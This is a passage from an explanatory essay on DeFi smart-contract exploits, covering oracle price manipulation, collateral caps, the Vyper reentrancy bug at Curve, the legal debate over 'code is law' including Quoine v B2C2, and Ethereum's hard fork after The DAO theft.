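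Whether the oracle failed depends partly on how failure is defined. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), accused Eisenberg of "oracle manipulation". Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* uses the term "oracle exploit" only when the oracle reports inaccurate data, not when it accurately reports prices from a manipulated market. By that definition Mango's oracle worked, because people had paid the prices it reported. Chainlink sells price feeds and has an obvious interest in this definition, but the distinction helps in deciding what to repair, since a more accurate feed would have delivered the same inflated price to Mango.

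### What the defences cost

A lending contract can use an average of recent prices, weighted by how long each price lasted, instead of the latest price. If an attacker raises a token's price from 100 to 400 dollars for one 12-second block, a 30-minute average rises only to 102 dollars. A flash loan can't move the average, because a price that rises and falls back within one transaction lasts no time. The attacker must use other funds to hold the price up while other traders sell.

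Keeping a price artificially high is expensive in a busy market but may be cheap in a thin one. A price held at 100 times its old level for only ten minutes would raise a half-hour average 34-fold. The average also lags behind genuine price changes. If a token crashes from 100 dollars to 20, the half-hour average is still about 73 dollars ten minutes later, and anyone may borrow 36 dollars against a token worth 20 without manipulating anything. A longer window makes the average harder to manipulate but increases the lag. Storing and combining old prices on the blockchain also costs gas, which *Ormer* (2024), a design for a manipulation-resistant oracle, is designed to reduce.

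Using several price sources is safer than using one if the contract combines them sensibly and an attacker cannot manipulate them all. The average of two quotes, 1 dollar and 1,001 dollars, is 501 dollars. Adding a third quote of 1 dollar and taking the median gives 1 dollar, so the false quote has no effect. The lending platform Nostra lost about 3.5 million dollars in September 2026 when its oracle blended an unmanipulated quote for Nostra's own token with one that apparently came from a tiny pool the attacker had set up. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) puts the resulting price at 8,306 times the real one and cites an estimate that the collateral was worth about 421 dollars. The company that supplied the feed says it had warned Nostra of the risk.

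But a median needs at least three markets with real trading, and a minor token may not have them. Eisenberg bought on all three of Mango's price sources, and the second bZx attacker moved prices on both exchanges that bZx relied on. Prices from outside the blockchain are harder to move by trading, but the contract's users must trust the computers that deliver them. In July 2026 an attacker compromised such computers at Ostium, a trading platform, and made false price reports pass as valid. The attacker then opened and closed large positions at a profit, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a single price update so that a small amount of collateral counted as billions of dollars.

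The remaining defence, lending less against doubtful collateral, helps only a little and forces honest borrowers to tie up more of their assets. Tectonic, a lending platform on the Cronos blockchain, lent only 20 percent against its own token, TONIC, so the price had to rise more than fivefold before an attack could be profitable. On 30 August 2026 an attacker raised it roughly a hundredfold in 20 minutes. TONIC worth one dollar before the attack then supported a loan of about 20 dollars. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) estimates that the attacker borrowed 75 million dollars, 245 times the value of all TONIC traded in the week before.

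A cap on total borrowing against a token works whatever the price does, because it replaces A in the formula with a smaller number. It gives designers, at Tectonic or elsewhere, a way to meet Szabo's condition that breaking in should cost more than the till holds. The drawbacks are that honest borrowers can't borrow once the cap is reached, and someone has to adjust it as markets grow or shrink. Even a very low cap would have inconvenienced few Tectonic users, because they had posted only about $26,000 worth of TONIC as collateral in the whole of August.

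A cap on collateral must also cover every way tokens can enter the contract. Moonwell, another lending platform, limited how much of a thinly traded token called MAMO users could supply as collateral, but enforced the limit only in its deposit function. On 27 August 2026 an attacker made an ordinary deposit, received shares for it, and then sent 53 million more MAMO directly to the contract's address. Tong had found the same kind of unrecorded transfer in WETH, where it did no harm, but at Moonwell it raised the value of every existing share 3.68 times. The attacker also drove the price of MAMO from about 1 cent to 43 cents, and the contract multiplied the inflated share value by the inflated price. BlockSec's *~$23M Lost* (2026) puts the loss at 9.1 million dollars and advises lenders to ignore unsolicited transfers when they value shares.

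Programmers can look for some of these weaknesses before a contract goes live. In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) extended Slither, the tool that had failed on The DAO's code, to trace how price data moves through a program. They report that their method reduced the price distortion in an attack from 55.56 percent to less than 5 percent. An error of 5 percent is harmless to a lender with a 50 percent limit, but a vault like Harvest's could still lose money to it.

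### How much the attacks have taken

Flash-loan attacks took 1.211 billion dollars in 72 incidents between February 2020 and July 2024, according to a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger that Chowdhary (2026) summarises in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*. That sum is about 18 percent of everything attackers stole from DeFi in the period. Until January 2022, manipulated price feeds caused most of the flash-loan losses, and faults in the contracts' own logic accounted for 28 percent. From then on, logic faults accounted for 55 percent.

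The study covers only attacks with flash loans, so it doesn't show that oracle manipulation as a whole is dying out. Neither Eisenberg nor the attacker at Nostra used one. TRM Labs, which counts price manipulation however the attacker finances it, had recorded 32 cases in 2026 by the time of the Tectonic attack, more than in any previous full year. These cases made up about one in eight hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, though their share of the stolen money had stayed flat.

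Loss figures depend on what they include. Estimates for Tectonic run from 74 million to 119.5 million dollars, but BlockSec's table lists only about 6 million, the amount that had left Cronos before the validators rolled the chain back. Most attacks are much smaller. TRM Labs recorded 207 hacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026, with a median loss of 219,000 dollars. Its report *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) classes 125 of them as smart contract exploits.

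## Whether agreeing to the code means agreeing to whatever it does

Eisenberg defended his trades at Mango Markets with much the same argument made for the raid on The DAO in the letter signed "The Attacker". The argument is that the losers chose to put their money into a program, anyone could read the program's rules, and the rules allowed what happened. If that defence is sound, an exploit is no different from any other profitable trade that the other side regrets. Whether it is sound depends on what a person agrees to by sending money to a smart contract.

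### The case for the text

People who use smart contracts could have used a bank or a broker, whose staff can reverse a mistaken payment, and courts could have examined the circumstances of the deal. But these institutions charge fees, take time and sometimes decide wrongly. According to *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, proponents of code-only contracts hope to avoid drafting costs, intervention by judges, opportunism by the other side and the ambiguity of written language. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, adds the fears that somebody will bribe or threaten the judge and that the loser will hide the assets before anyone can collect.

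A contract that pays by fixed rules removes these worries only if the payment is final. If a judge can take the money back because the outcome looks wrong, the user again depends on the judge's opinion, and has no bank to turn to. Outsiders rely on finality too. A lender accepts WETH as collateral without asking how the borrower got it. If a court could cancel an earlier transfer because somebody had meant something else, the lender would have to investigate the history of every token.

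Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, describes smart contracts as a new form of "preemptive self-help", in which the parties make a breach impossible beforehand instead of suing after it. Raskin argues that legislatures and courts should not discourage this, though he accepts that they may have to police some unconscionable contracts that are very costly to revoke or modify.

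Punishing the person who took the money is fair only if they could have found out beforehand what the rules forbade. Anyone can read a contract's code, but nobody can look up what its developers intended. A trader who buys a token on one exchange and sells it for more on another also takes a profit that somebody would have preferred to keep, but hardly anyone calls that theft. If intent decides which profits are legitimate, traders have to guess which ones qualify, and the answer may differ between countries. Byrne (2023), in *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law*, notes that a French court had just excused the exploiters of Platypus Finance, a decentralised exchange, for what American prosecutors in the Mango Markets case were calling a federal felony.

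The French ruling set off an argument between Byrne, a technology lawyer, and Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the crypto firm Delphi Digital. The Defiant's *Code is Law Question Raised Again as French Court Rules “Yes”* reports Shapiro's view that "code must be law for DeFi to work". He meant that people who use these systems should be able to agree that the code's outcome is final and binding, not that code is literally law. Shapiro conceded that the systems are still insecure and produce nasty surprises, but he objected to users who enjoy a system beyond the reach of censors and officials until they lose money, and then ask the courts for help.

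The charge of inconsistency is fair against people who sell DeFi as a place without courts, but weaker against a depositor who never took that pitch as a waiver of any rights. The industry was also divided over Shapiro's position, and CoinDesk reported that many people in DeFi wanted Platypus to appeal. His argument supports letting people choose to accept the code's outcome as final, but it doesn't show that they made that choice by clicking a button. The DAO at least asked for this consent in words, in the clause that put the code above every description of it. Where a contract has no such terms, somebody has to work out from other evidence what its users agreed to.

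### The case for intent

A customer who leaves a coat at a cloakroom accepts the rule that whoever presents the ticket gets the coat, but that doesn't mean the customer has agreed to give the coat to someone who prints a copy of the ticket. Everybody knows the rule's purpose, and agreeing to the rule means agreeing to that purpose. Similarly, members of The DAO accepted the split procedure because they knew it as a way to leave with their own share. If an outsider had explained a plan to take five shares with one set of tokens, they would not have agreed to it.

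Nobody can write rules for everything, which limits how far supporters of the text can argue that the members should have written a better rule. Rodrigues's *Law and the Blockchain* starts from the point that all contracts are incomplete, because bargaining over every contingency costs too much and people cannot foresee them all. The law supplies default rules for the gaps in an ordinary contract. Smart contracts are just as incomplete but operate without those default rules. Their gaps are also harder to see. A reader can notice that a paper contract does not cover some event, but a program produces a result for the event anyway, possibly one that nobody chose.

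Publishing the code also gives users less notice of the rules than it seems to. Most users cannot read it, and even the designer of Solidity missed the flaw in The DAO when reviewing it. The only terms an ordinary depositor sees are the website, the documentation and the buttons on the screen. The people who read the code most closely are often looking for something to exploit, and they can hardly be said to lack fair notice. The attacker on The DAO had to write a special contract to re-enter splitDAO, which nobody would do in the honest belief that this was how members collect their share.

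Byrne objects to "code is law" because he thinks treating power as legal authority is a mistake. He compares the operator of a server to the host of a cookout. The law lets the host throw out an uninvited guest, but that does not make the host a lawgiver. DeFi differs because courts find it hard to stop a contract that nobody controls, but Byrne sees this as a fact about enforcement that gives the contract no legal authority of its own.

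Byrne still considers code legally relevant. He borrows from Werner Menski, a scholar of legal systems in Asia and Africa, the idea that law in practice is a mixture of state rules, custom and morality. Code that nobody can change adds to that mixture, and judges will have to consider the code, the terms on which its authors released it, and what its users understood by it. Byrne read the Platypus ruling as an early sign of this. He and Shapiro are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. Both want the code to weigh heavily in a dispute, but Shapiro wants users to be able to make it decisive.

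Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (February 2026) that only law determines which of the actions code makes possible are permissible. Code gains legal force through a statute or through a private instrument the law recognises, such as a contract, a trust or a company. For example, a 2022 amendment to the American Uniform Commercial Code defines "control" of an electronic record by what the holder can technically do, and gives certain buyers clean title on that basis. Private parties can also agree that a smart contract's execution counts as performance of their bargain.

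On this view, the parties cannot agree to shut out the courts altogether. The three lawyers call that attempt "code deference" and say it fails because no private agreement can override mandatory rules or replace judgments about good faith. Their example is bZx, the platform where two of the earliest flash-loan losses occurred. The members of its DAO had relied on smart contracts alone to organise their venture. After a later hack that cost 55 million dollars, a court treated the members as a general partnership, which the lawyers say exposed each of them to liability for the whole loss.

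This leaves Shapiro's users with much of what he wants, if they made an agreement. Klass, a contract scholar at Georgetown, notes that academics disagree on whether using a smart contract always creates a legal contract, and on whether code is comparable to a written contract. An exploiter who denies having a contract with the depositors cannot also claim that they promised anything.

Relying on intent raises the question of whose intent counts. The DAO had thousands of investors, besides its developers and curators, but they would all have given the same account of what splitting was for. Intent is harder to settle in the case of Mango Markets, because its developers deliberately let traders borrow against unrealised gains, which is what Eisenberg did. They hadn't meant to lend against a price that the borrower had just pushed up himself, but nobody wrote that limit down, so a court has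 to reconstruct it. A trader who studied the code and relied on it honestly may then lose to people who read only the website.

### Which software, on which chain

Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argues that the code itself can be ambiguous, whatever weight one gives it. He accepts that smart contracts may still turn out to be more predictable than legal ones.

He begins with a famous American case about 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken. The buyer expected young birds fit for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge consulted dictionaries, the negotiations, trade usage, government inspection standards and market prices. He found evidence on both sides and ruled against the buyer, who had failed to prove the narrower meaning. Programs seem free of this kind of ambiguity. In the Python programming language, for example, 2\*\*3 means two to the power of three,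 which is 8.

But the answer is 8 only because Python's users agree on what two asterisks mean. The language's creator, Guido van Rossum, could have made them the sign for multiplication, and then the answer would be 6. The meaning of other expressions has changed between versions of Python. In Python 2.7.15, 3/2 gives 1 because the slash discards the remainder, while in Python 3.7.1 it gives 1.5. Neither result is an error, and the expression doesn't show which version to use. Grimmelmann argues that no program can determine its own meaning. That takes something outside the program, such as a manual, a mathematical definition or a standard piece of software, and each of these has authority only because people accept it.

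Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. Tong's proof about WETH holds only as long as people run software that follows the rules Tong assumed.

Blockchain users sometimes stop agreeing on the rules. In 2017, Bitcoin's users adopted new rules that moved some transaction data to a different part of the block. Many expected a second change, which would have raised the maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 8. The community could not agree on it, and the chain split in two. Bitcoin kept its limit of roughly 1 megabyte, while Bitcoin Cash went to 8 and later to 32, so whether a 32-megabyte block is valid depends on the chain. Ethereum's users split in the same way after The DAO theft, and the attacker's gains exist on only one of the resulting chains.

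Grimmelmann cites another scholar, Adam Kolber, for the point that somebody who agrees to follow the code, in the broad sense, has also agreed that a hard fork may change it. This is a problem for an exploiter who relies only on the code. The software that let the attacker take the ether also let everybody else install different software, so if whatever the system permits is legitimate, the fork is too. But the same argument would also excuse a majority that confiscated the savings of an unpopular minority.

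Grimmelmann's objection also applies to fewer cases than his paper's title suggests. On 17 June 2016 Ethereum was a single chain, and every node computed the same result from splitDAO. The parties to that dispute knew exactly what the code had done, but disagreed about whether the result should count. The ambiguity Grimmelmann describes matters in rarer cases, when there are two candidates for the text. Then the only way to choose is to ask what the people concerned took the code to be, and the evidence for that is much the same as for intent: documentation, common practice and what everyone believed they were using.

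### A lock that existed only in the source code

On 30 July 2023 attackers emptied several pools on the exchange Curve. Curve's programmers had written the pools in Vyper, a smart contract language. People write and read a contract's source code, but Ethereum stores and runs bytecode, low-level instructions that hardly anyone reads. A program called a compiler translates the source code into bytecode.

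Vyper has built-in reentrancy locks. The programmer marks a function as "nonreentrant" and names its lock, and functions that use the same name are meant to share one lock. According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, the names serve no other purpose.

The compiler has to reserve a place in the contract's storage for each lock. In versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0, it ignored the locks' names and reserved a separate place for each function's lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows that in the bytecode of one affected contract, the function for adding money to the pool checked storage slot 0 and the function for removing money checked slot 2. Both locks worked, but because they were separate, a contract that received ether from the removal function could call the deposit function before the removal had finished. The DAO would have had the same weakness if only its splitDAO function had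 been locked.

The developers introduced the fault while fixing an earlier one. A previous version of the compiler had placed locks in storage that ordinary variables were also using. In one investment vault, the lock shared a slot with the management fee. To correct this, the developers moved the code that assigned the slots, but they dropped the line that checked whether a name already had one. They had no test in which two functions shared a lock. The compiler's list of storage slots in version 0.3.0 would also have misled anyone who inspected it, because each new entry for a name overwrote the previous one, so the list showed a single lock with unexplained gaps after it.

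The developers noticed the gaps but thought they were wasted space. Version 0.3.1 fixed the fault in November 2021, four months after it appeared, and added the missing test. But the team did not realise what the fault meant for contracts already in use, and did not warn the affected projects. Those contracts ran without a shared lock for another twenty months. CertiK's *Vyper Incident Analysis* puts the total loss at 52 million dollars.

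A depositor who had read the published source line by line, as the case for the text requires, would have concluded that this attack was impossible. If the text is the bytecode, that depositor consented to a rule that no person had written and very few could have discovered. But the attackers broke the text if it is the source, and then anyone who believes that "code is law" should side with the depositors.

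Vyper's developers and users all took one name to mean one lock, as documented, and they called the compiler's behavior a bug when they discovered it. This counts against defending the attackers on the ground that "Vyper 0.2.15" means whatever its compiler does. Grimmelmann has an example that shows why that idea isn't absurd. The C standard leaves zero to the power of zero undefined, yet many compilers return 1, and it isn't obvious whether the standard or the practice should prevail. Vyper's documentation and practice didn't differ in this way. The DAO had lacked a specification, but the Curve pools' source code contained the intended rule, in the word "nonreentrant" and the name beside it.

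### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Judges had to deal with a surprise produced by two programs in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a conventional cryptocurrency exchange, which kept its customers' balances in its own database, so no smart contract was involved. But the parties had left their trading to software, and the software did as its authors had programmed it to do. The events ran as follows:

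1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed about 98 percent of the standing offers to buy and sell that kept the market going. It stopped placing new ones for trades between ether and bitcoin, and since somebody had switched off the relevant warning, nobody noticed.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up the offers that remained.
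3. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software checked whether two customers, who had borrowed ether to speculate, could still repay it. It valued their debts at the prices in the almost empty market, concluded that they could not, and placed orders in their names to buy ether at the best price available.
4. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that normally worked out its prices from the twenty best offers on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a fixed price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so it offered ether at that price or a hair below.
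5. The exchange matched the orders, in thirteen trades.

The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so B2C2 had sold at 250 times that price. It received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12.4. The two customers did not have that much bitcoin, so their accounts went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use said that once the exchange had filled an order, the action was "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website warned that the company might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this warning had never become part of the contract, and that nothing in the contract entitled Quoine to cancel. The warning seems to be the kind of document the case for intent relies on, but publishing an explanation is not enough unless the parties have agreed to it.

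### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, as in other countries with English-style law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. The branch of law called equity offers a more flexible remedy in Singapore. It lets a court set aside a contract, which stands until then, even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

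For a contract to be void, the mistake must concern one of its terms. The court illustrated this with an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. The sale stood if the seller merely knew that the trainer believed the oats were old, but not if the seller knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

Applying this to programs is awkward, because a program can't know anything and the people involved were asleep during the trades. The four judges in the majority looked to the programmers. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so what they did on 19 April followed from decisions that somebody had made earlier. The judges therefore asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed its software, knew or should have known when he wrote it that only a party acting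 under a mistake would ever accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he set the price to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a programmer who discovered a mistake later could leave the program running to profit from it.

Boonen passed the test. His program needed a price even when the market was empty, and he wanted one that would protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He started with a very high figure, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and had never considered customers with borrowed ether. The trial judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also held that the two customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The programs had set the price, and the customers' mistake was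 to assume that the exchange would not break down.

Quoine had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting in person just before the deal, knowing the state of the market. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the trades before they became binding. B2C2 won its contract claim and was entitled to the value of the trades, but the trial judge declined to order delivery of the bitcoin, whose price had risen steeply since the trades.

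The result favours the text, but the reasoning does little to help exploiters. Boonen kept the proceeds because of what he had not known or intended. Somebody who writes a contract to call splitDAO five times, or who buys up a thin market to borrow against it, knows what the other side has overlooked. The victims would still have to show that they had a contract with the exploiter and were mistaken about one of its terms. The DAO's clause might even have helped them show a mistake. If the code contained all the terms, a member who believed that each token could leave the fund only once was mistaken about a term, and the attacker knew it.

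The majority held that each contract arose when one program's offer met the other's acceptance, and looked back to the time of programming only to establish what the programmer knew. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticises the judgment for a slightly different view, that the contracts came into being when the parties started their programs, and calls that view apparently nonsensical. A more serious limit of the majority's test is that it works only when a programmer's decisions explain the outcome. The trial judge had already said that the law would have to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

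### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the majority's test was impossible to meet, because it required Boonen to have foreseen the particular breakdown or to have believed that any trade at 10 bitcoin must be an error. Courts normally judge a mistake by looking instead at the market on the day, and in April 2017 nothing in the market explained a price 250 times too high.

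He proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances in which the programs had traded. If such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, a court should be able to undo the contract. B2C2 itself had reacted this way when Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had read the same email as a sign of innocence, reasoning that a man who had planned to exploit a failure would not have reported it.

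"Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He accepted that the customers had made no mistake about a term, and he did not want such contracts to be automatically void. B2C2's program might have sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer before anybody woke up, and a flexible remedy would let the court protect that buyer. Here no such buyer had appeared, and reversing the trades would only have deprived B2C2 of a windfall. He compared the case to one he had decided in England, in which a car's seller had mistakenly left a valuable registration number on it. The buyer had done nothing wrong, but he had not paid for the number and had to pay its value.

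Quoine's carelessness did not change Mance's view. He pointed out that the traders would have been in the same position if a mouse had eaten the cable. He was also not persuaded by the argument that Quoine could have written a better cancellation clause, because the same could be said in nearly every case in which courts grant relief for mistake.

His test suits extreme cases, such as a price 250 times too high, which no informed person could take for a bargain. At Harvest Finance the attacker needed only slight errors in Curve's prices, repeated many times, and a reasonable trader who saw one of those trades might have thought it a good deal. The majority's question about purpose would work better there, since the attacker had created the errors to profit from them. But the majority's approach also lets an innocent party keep an accidental gain of any size.

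### The reasonable coder

The court in *Quoine* had to decide whether a contract stood, and the meaning of the code was not in dispute. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on reforming the law of England and Wales, addressed disputes over meaning in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (November 2021). It proposed that a court ask what a coded term would mean to a reasonable person who knows the programming language. This "reasonable coder" would explain what the code appeared to instruct the computer to do, and the judge would then decide the legal question.

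In the commission's example, Alice and Bob have a contract, written only in code, that transfers 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week. An unforeseen upgrade to the programming language changes how the program runs, and in week three it transfers 5. Bob argues that he owed only what the program transferred. If the code means whatever the computer does, Bob is right and Alice cannot even claim a breach. But a reasonable coder could read the program and say that it called for 10.

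English courts had recently faced a related question over a tax return. A taxpayer named Tooth had entered a loss in the wrong box and explained this in a space for comments. The tax authority's computer could read the boxes but not the comments, and the authority argued that only the boxes counted. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that a document in English does not change its meaning because a machine reads it first. The court did not decide whether the same is true of documents written in computer language. The commission concluded that code can mean one thing to a person and another to a machine, and that a court should adopt the human meaning because it is better evidence of what the parties agreed.

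This test would give a clear result for the Curve pools, because any coder who knew Vyper would have said that two functions with the same lock name could not run at the same time. The advice assumes that a contract's terms are normally in the source code. It recommends that parties say so expressly, because if they put their terms in bytecode that no human can read, the code means whatever it does when it runs.

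The DAO is a harder case because its source code and bytecode agreed. A coder might report that splitDAO appeared to pay each member one share and then cancel the tokens, which is how experienced reviewers had read it. A coder who had seen Vessenes' warning might report that it allowed repeated payments. The commission wants the coder to consider context as well as syntax, which favours the first reading because everyone knew what a split was for. But the commission does not say how suspicious a reasonable coder should be.

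The test also does little for people who cannot code. Herbert Smith Freehills, a law firm, expects particular problems with consumer contracts. For mistakes in contracts that computers make for their owners, the commission recommended that courts clarify whose knowledge matters, when, and what kind of knowledge is required, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*. The Singapore judges had disagreed on these points.

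Its most practical advice was to settle as much as possible in writing beforehand. PoliticsHome's *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts* mentions clauses that allocate the risk of faulty code and clauses that explain how any ordinary language in the agreement relates to the program. The DAO had a clause of the second kind, which ranked the program above the description. The opposite ranking would have given the investors a much better case in court, but they would still have had to find the attacker, and no judge could have made the child DAO return the ether.

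## How Ethereum reversed the DAO theft and refused a later rescue

The people who ran Ethereum's software, unlike judges, could change the record of who held the ether. They had until mid-July 2016, when the waiting period on the attacker's child DAO ended, to decide whether to accept the loss, freeze the stolen ether or move it back.

### Three choices

Freezing or moving the ether required a fork, which is a change in the rules that a blockchain's software applies to new blocks. Nobody can impose a fork, because participants choose which software to run. A soft fork tightens the rules, so updated software rejects some transactions that the old software accepts. The old software still accepts every block that meets the stricter rules, so only a majority of the miners has to switch. A hard fork changes the rules in a way that makes old software reject some new blocks. If some participants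 refuse the change, the chain splits into two chains with a shared history and separate currencies.

According to Hacking Distributed (2016), investors would lose between 30 and 100 percent of their money without a fork, depending on how events played out. A soft fork would trap the stolen ether permanently and let them share the rest, at 0.70 ether for each ether invested. A hard fork could return everything.

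The argument started within hours of the theft, in a chat between developers and exchange operators. *Will ETH Survive?* (Shin, 2022) reproduces the chat. Dino Mark, one of the three researchers who had called for a moratorium on The DAO, asked the exchanges to stop trading. He predicted that ether would fall to 50 cents unless the network reversed the theft. Philip Potter of the exchange Bitfinex answered that the problem was with The DAO, not ether. He added that the consequences would be far-reaching if governments learned they could pressure a supposedly leaderless system into a reversal. Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex, another exchange, thought an unreliable blockchain would frighten the market more than a theft.

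The word "rollback" alarmed the exchanges most, because a rollback would have cancelled everybody's transactions since the theft. Buterin ruled one out in capital letters the same day and proposed a soft fork instead.

### Draining the fund to save it

About 70 percent of the ether was still in The DAO, exposed to the same flaw. Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum Foundation developer and one of The DAO's curators, gathered some colleagues into a group they called Robin Hood. They planned a counter-exploit, using the flaw themselves to move the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

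According to Junion, the group first had to join somebody else's split proposal, because one of their own would have taken seven days. They picked number 71, which was about to close, but Van de Sande's internet connection in Rio de Janeiro failed half an hour before the deadline. The next day the others were busy.

On 21 June somebody began draining The DAO again, a few ether at a time. The group joined split number 78, and some large investors gave it 6 million tokens. The fund had 0.7 ether left for every 100 tokens, so each run of splitDAO with those tokens would have moved about 42,000 ether. More attackers joined, but the group outpaced them and secured 7.2 million ether. ForkLog reproduces Van de Sande's public notice: "DAO IS BEING SECURELY DRAINED. DO NOT PANIC."

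The rescuers had as good a claim to their 7.2 million ether under the contract's text as the attacker had to 3.6 million, because they had run the same function in the same unintended way. Unlike the attacker, they meant to return the money, but investors had to trust them to do so. They also couldn't return it immediately, because the new child DAO imposed the same waiting period as the attacker's.

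### Why the soft fork failed

The soft fork was meant to gain time, and *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) presented it as a temporary freeze that would reverse no transaction. Miners who ran the new version of Geth, the Ethereum Foundation's node software, could vote on it through the gas limit, the cap on computation per block. Supporters would lower the limit from 4.7 million, and opponents would leave it unchanged. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, around 30 June, these miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, except for a few approved accounts that could return it to its owners.

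On 28 June, two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed described a flaw in the planned soft fork. Even a failed transaction normally costs its sender gas, but under the soft fork miners would discard certain transactions, and their senders would pay nothing. An attacker could therefore send a program that performed a million pointless calculations and touched the DAO thief's child DAO in its last line. The miner would run all the calculations before finding the forbidden call and discarding the transaction unpaid. The attacker could also offer an enormous gas price, which nobody would ever collect, to make miners pick these transactions first. Blocks would end up empty, at almost no cost to the attacker.

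Miners could not screen for the forbidden address before running a program, because a program can disguise the address and compute it as it runs. In general, nobody can tell what a program will do without running it. Banning the senders or lowering the gas limit would have helped only a little.

The Ethereum Foundation confirmed the problem the same day. Lange (2016) pointed out in *Security Alert* that miners could avoid it by voting against the soft fork, and that no ether could leave the affected DAOs before 14 July anyway. The miners changed their votes, and the soft fork never took effect.

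Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued more broadly that any majority of miners who tried to exclude transactions based on their effects would expose themselves to the same attack. It also objected to soft forks on principle, because accepting a set of rules does not mean accepting every stricter set. For example, if miners processed payments only between people with government identification, old software would accept the change, even though many of the people running it had joined to avoid such requirements.

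### Block 1,920,000

That left doing nothing or a hard fork. Announcing the plan on 15 July, Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that time was short. The fork went as follows:

1. The developers listed The DAO, all its child DAOs and the side accounts attached to them, as they stood at block 1,880,000.
2. Somebody deployed a refund contract on the ordinary chain, where anyone could inspect it.
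3. At the start of block 1,920,000, on 20 July, the updated software set the balance of every listed account to zero and added the ether to the refund contract's balance. No key-holder signed anything and no contract function ran.
4. Updated miners wrote "dao-hard-fork" into that block and the next nine, so that software on either side could tell which chain it was looking at.

The fork moved about 12 million ether, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), and changed nothing else. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change" because the rules for transactions, blocks and contracts stayed the same.

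The refund contract was tiny. A holder called its withdraw function, which took the holder's DAO tokens and then paid 1 ether for every 100 of them. It collected the tokens before it sent the ether, the order that splitDAO had got wrong. A second function let a trustee take out the surplus, which it computed as

surplus = B + R − T

where B is the ether still in the contract, R the tokens that holders have handed in and T all the tokens in existence, with 100 tokens counted as 1. Suppose 120 ether arrives against tokens worth 100, and holders redeem 30. The contract then has 90 ether and owes 70, and the formula gives the trustee 90 + 30 − 100 = 20. The trustee could never touch what the remaining holders were owed.

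The surplus was for cases the simple exchange did not cover, and Buterin put the curator's share at about 463,000 ether on the first day. Most holders did not need the surplus. CoinDesk's *DAO Stakeholders Begin Withdrawing Their Ethers* reported 1,188 withdrawals in six hours, totaling 43 percent of the money.

The fork left the attacker's transactions in the record, along with every unrelated payment between 17 June and 20 July. It added a transfer that no existing rule allowed, and its opponents objected to that transfer. People often say instead that the fork erased the theft from history. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* (2024) says the chain reverted to its state before the attack, and Junion says much the same. Such a rollback would have cancelled a month of other people's transactions.

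### How the choice was made

Ethereum had no procedure for deciding whether to reverse the theft. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) compares the episode to a state of emergency in a country whose constitution does not mention emergencies, so nobody knows who may declare one. Supporters of the fork argued that people should have the final say over software, that the theft was big enough to justify acting, and that acting would keep regulators away. Opponents feared that technical repairs would lead to political ones. They also called the fork a bailout because several of its promoters had invested in The DAO.

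The developers used Carbonvote, a website that counted one vote per ether held. The result would decide only Geth's default setting, and users could still choose the other option. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) gives the split as 87.28 percent for the fork and 12.72 percent against.

But only 4.5 percent of all ether took part, according to a governance essay by Buterin in *Proof of Stake*. The winning side held less than 4 percent of the currency, and the total ether voted was about as much as the attacker had taken. Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* adds that the voting window closed in less than 24 hours and that the organisers announced it only on a blog, Twitter and Reddit. Kathleen Breitman, who wrote the article, had a commercial interest in the argument because she was building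 Tezos, a rival blockchain with formal voting, but the short window and limited publicity she describes still make it harder to treat the vote as a mandate.

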